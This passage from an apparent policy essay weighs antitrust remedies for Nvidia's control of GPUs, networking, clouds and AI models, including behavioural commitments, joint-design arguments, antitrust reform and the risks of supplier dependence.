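If a company agrees to several of these duties, an authority can combine them without proving a violation. In 2022 Amazon settled two European Commission investigations by promising not to use private data about outside sellers for its own retail business and to treat their offers the same as its own when choosing which to feature. The promises last five to seven years, and an independent trustee monitors them. If Amazon breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual sales without proving an abuse of dominance.

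Nvidia could similarly promise to fill orders in a set sequence, charge the same price for GPUs whether or not customers also buy its networking equipment, and keep AI labs' secrets from its own model developers. These promises would restrict Nvidia less than a break-up would, and customers would have somewhere to complain.

But Nvidia would have a large say in the terms, and an authority that wanted to close the case quickly might accept weak terms. No court would decide whether the original conduct was lawful, so other suppliers would learn little about what they may do. Five years is also a long time in AI. A promise written in 2021 about access to GPUs would probably not have covered revenue sharing with neoclouds or the ranking of open-weight models.

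Large customers could write similar protections into their supply contracts, with fixed delivery dates and compensation for delays. Microsoft could probably get such terms, but a new neocloud probably couldn't.

### The case for leaving Nvidia free

The best argument against new restrictions is that chips, networks and software often work better when one company designs them together. NVLink's 72-GPU groups speed up mixture-of-experts models because Nvidia planned the chip, switch and communication software as one system. Separate companies that had to agree on each change might take longer or choose the design that suited the slowest of them.

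The argument from joint design is weaker further up the stack. Engineers who design a GPU have to know how its kernels and network will work, but they don't need Nvidia to publish Nemotron, own part of OpenAI or decide who may rent a neocloud's machines. Joint design is therefore a good reason not to split CUDA or NVLink from Nvidia's GPUs, but it doesn't justify exempting all of Nvidia's other activities from restrictions.

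Huang also argues that the United States should lead at every layer of the AI stack, so that other countries build on American technology. Restrictions on Nvidia could weaken an American company while Chinese ones remained free to combine chips, clouds and models. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, where Chinese developers have been ahead. It hardly applies to clouds or closed models, because American companies that Nvidia doesn't own already lead in both. Ramzanali also wants to protect American leadership in AI, but concludes that an uncompetitive cloud market would harm it.

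Governments could also strengthen ordinary antitrust law without restructuring the industry. Progressive Policy Institute's *Invigorating Antitrust Without Stifling Economic Progress* (2025) favours a reform aimed at companies that use a monopoly in one market to impair competition in another. It would apply to all monopolists, so legislators would not have to define the AI stack in a statute. California lawmakers are considering whether state law should distinguish more clearly between building an ecosystem and using market power to shape it, according to Tearsheet's *The antitrust question is moving up the stack*. But litigation may be too slow to help a neocloud that loses its supply of GPUs, which could go bankrupt within a year. The government's case against IBM lasted 13 years.

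### The case against

Critics worry first about dependence on one supplier. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) put Nvidia's share of the GPUs used for AI at 80 to 95 percent. Large buyers have more choice now, but many smaller ones still rely on Nvidia. A design fault, a dispute or a change in export rules could affect their chips, cloud, model and tools at once if one company supplied them all. Separation would help only partly, because an independent cloud that ran on Nvidia's GPUs would still depend on Nvidia.

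Customers may also invest less if they expect Nvidia to enter their market. Lost investment is hard to measure because nobody can count the start-ups that investors declined to fund. A clear limit on what Nvidia may do would reassure investors even if Nvidia had no plans to compete, much as TSMC's promise reassures chip designers. A vague duty to be fair would reassure them less, because they couldn't predict how an authority would apply it.

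The worry about concentrated power goes beyond prices. Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia is building a shield of concentrated power* points to the industry's dependence on CUDA and to Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave. The article overstates its case when it claims that the French competition authority found Nvidia was probably abusing its position. But even if every contract is lawful, a company that supplies scarce chips, guarantees loans, owns shares in competing labs and sets conditions on tenants can influence which AI businesses survive.

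Governments may find Nvidia's influence over its customers useful. Asking one company to limit Chinese tenants is easier than inspecting hundreds of clouds, so officials have a reason to tolerate that influence. The customers can't vote on or appeal against the conditions placed on them.
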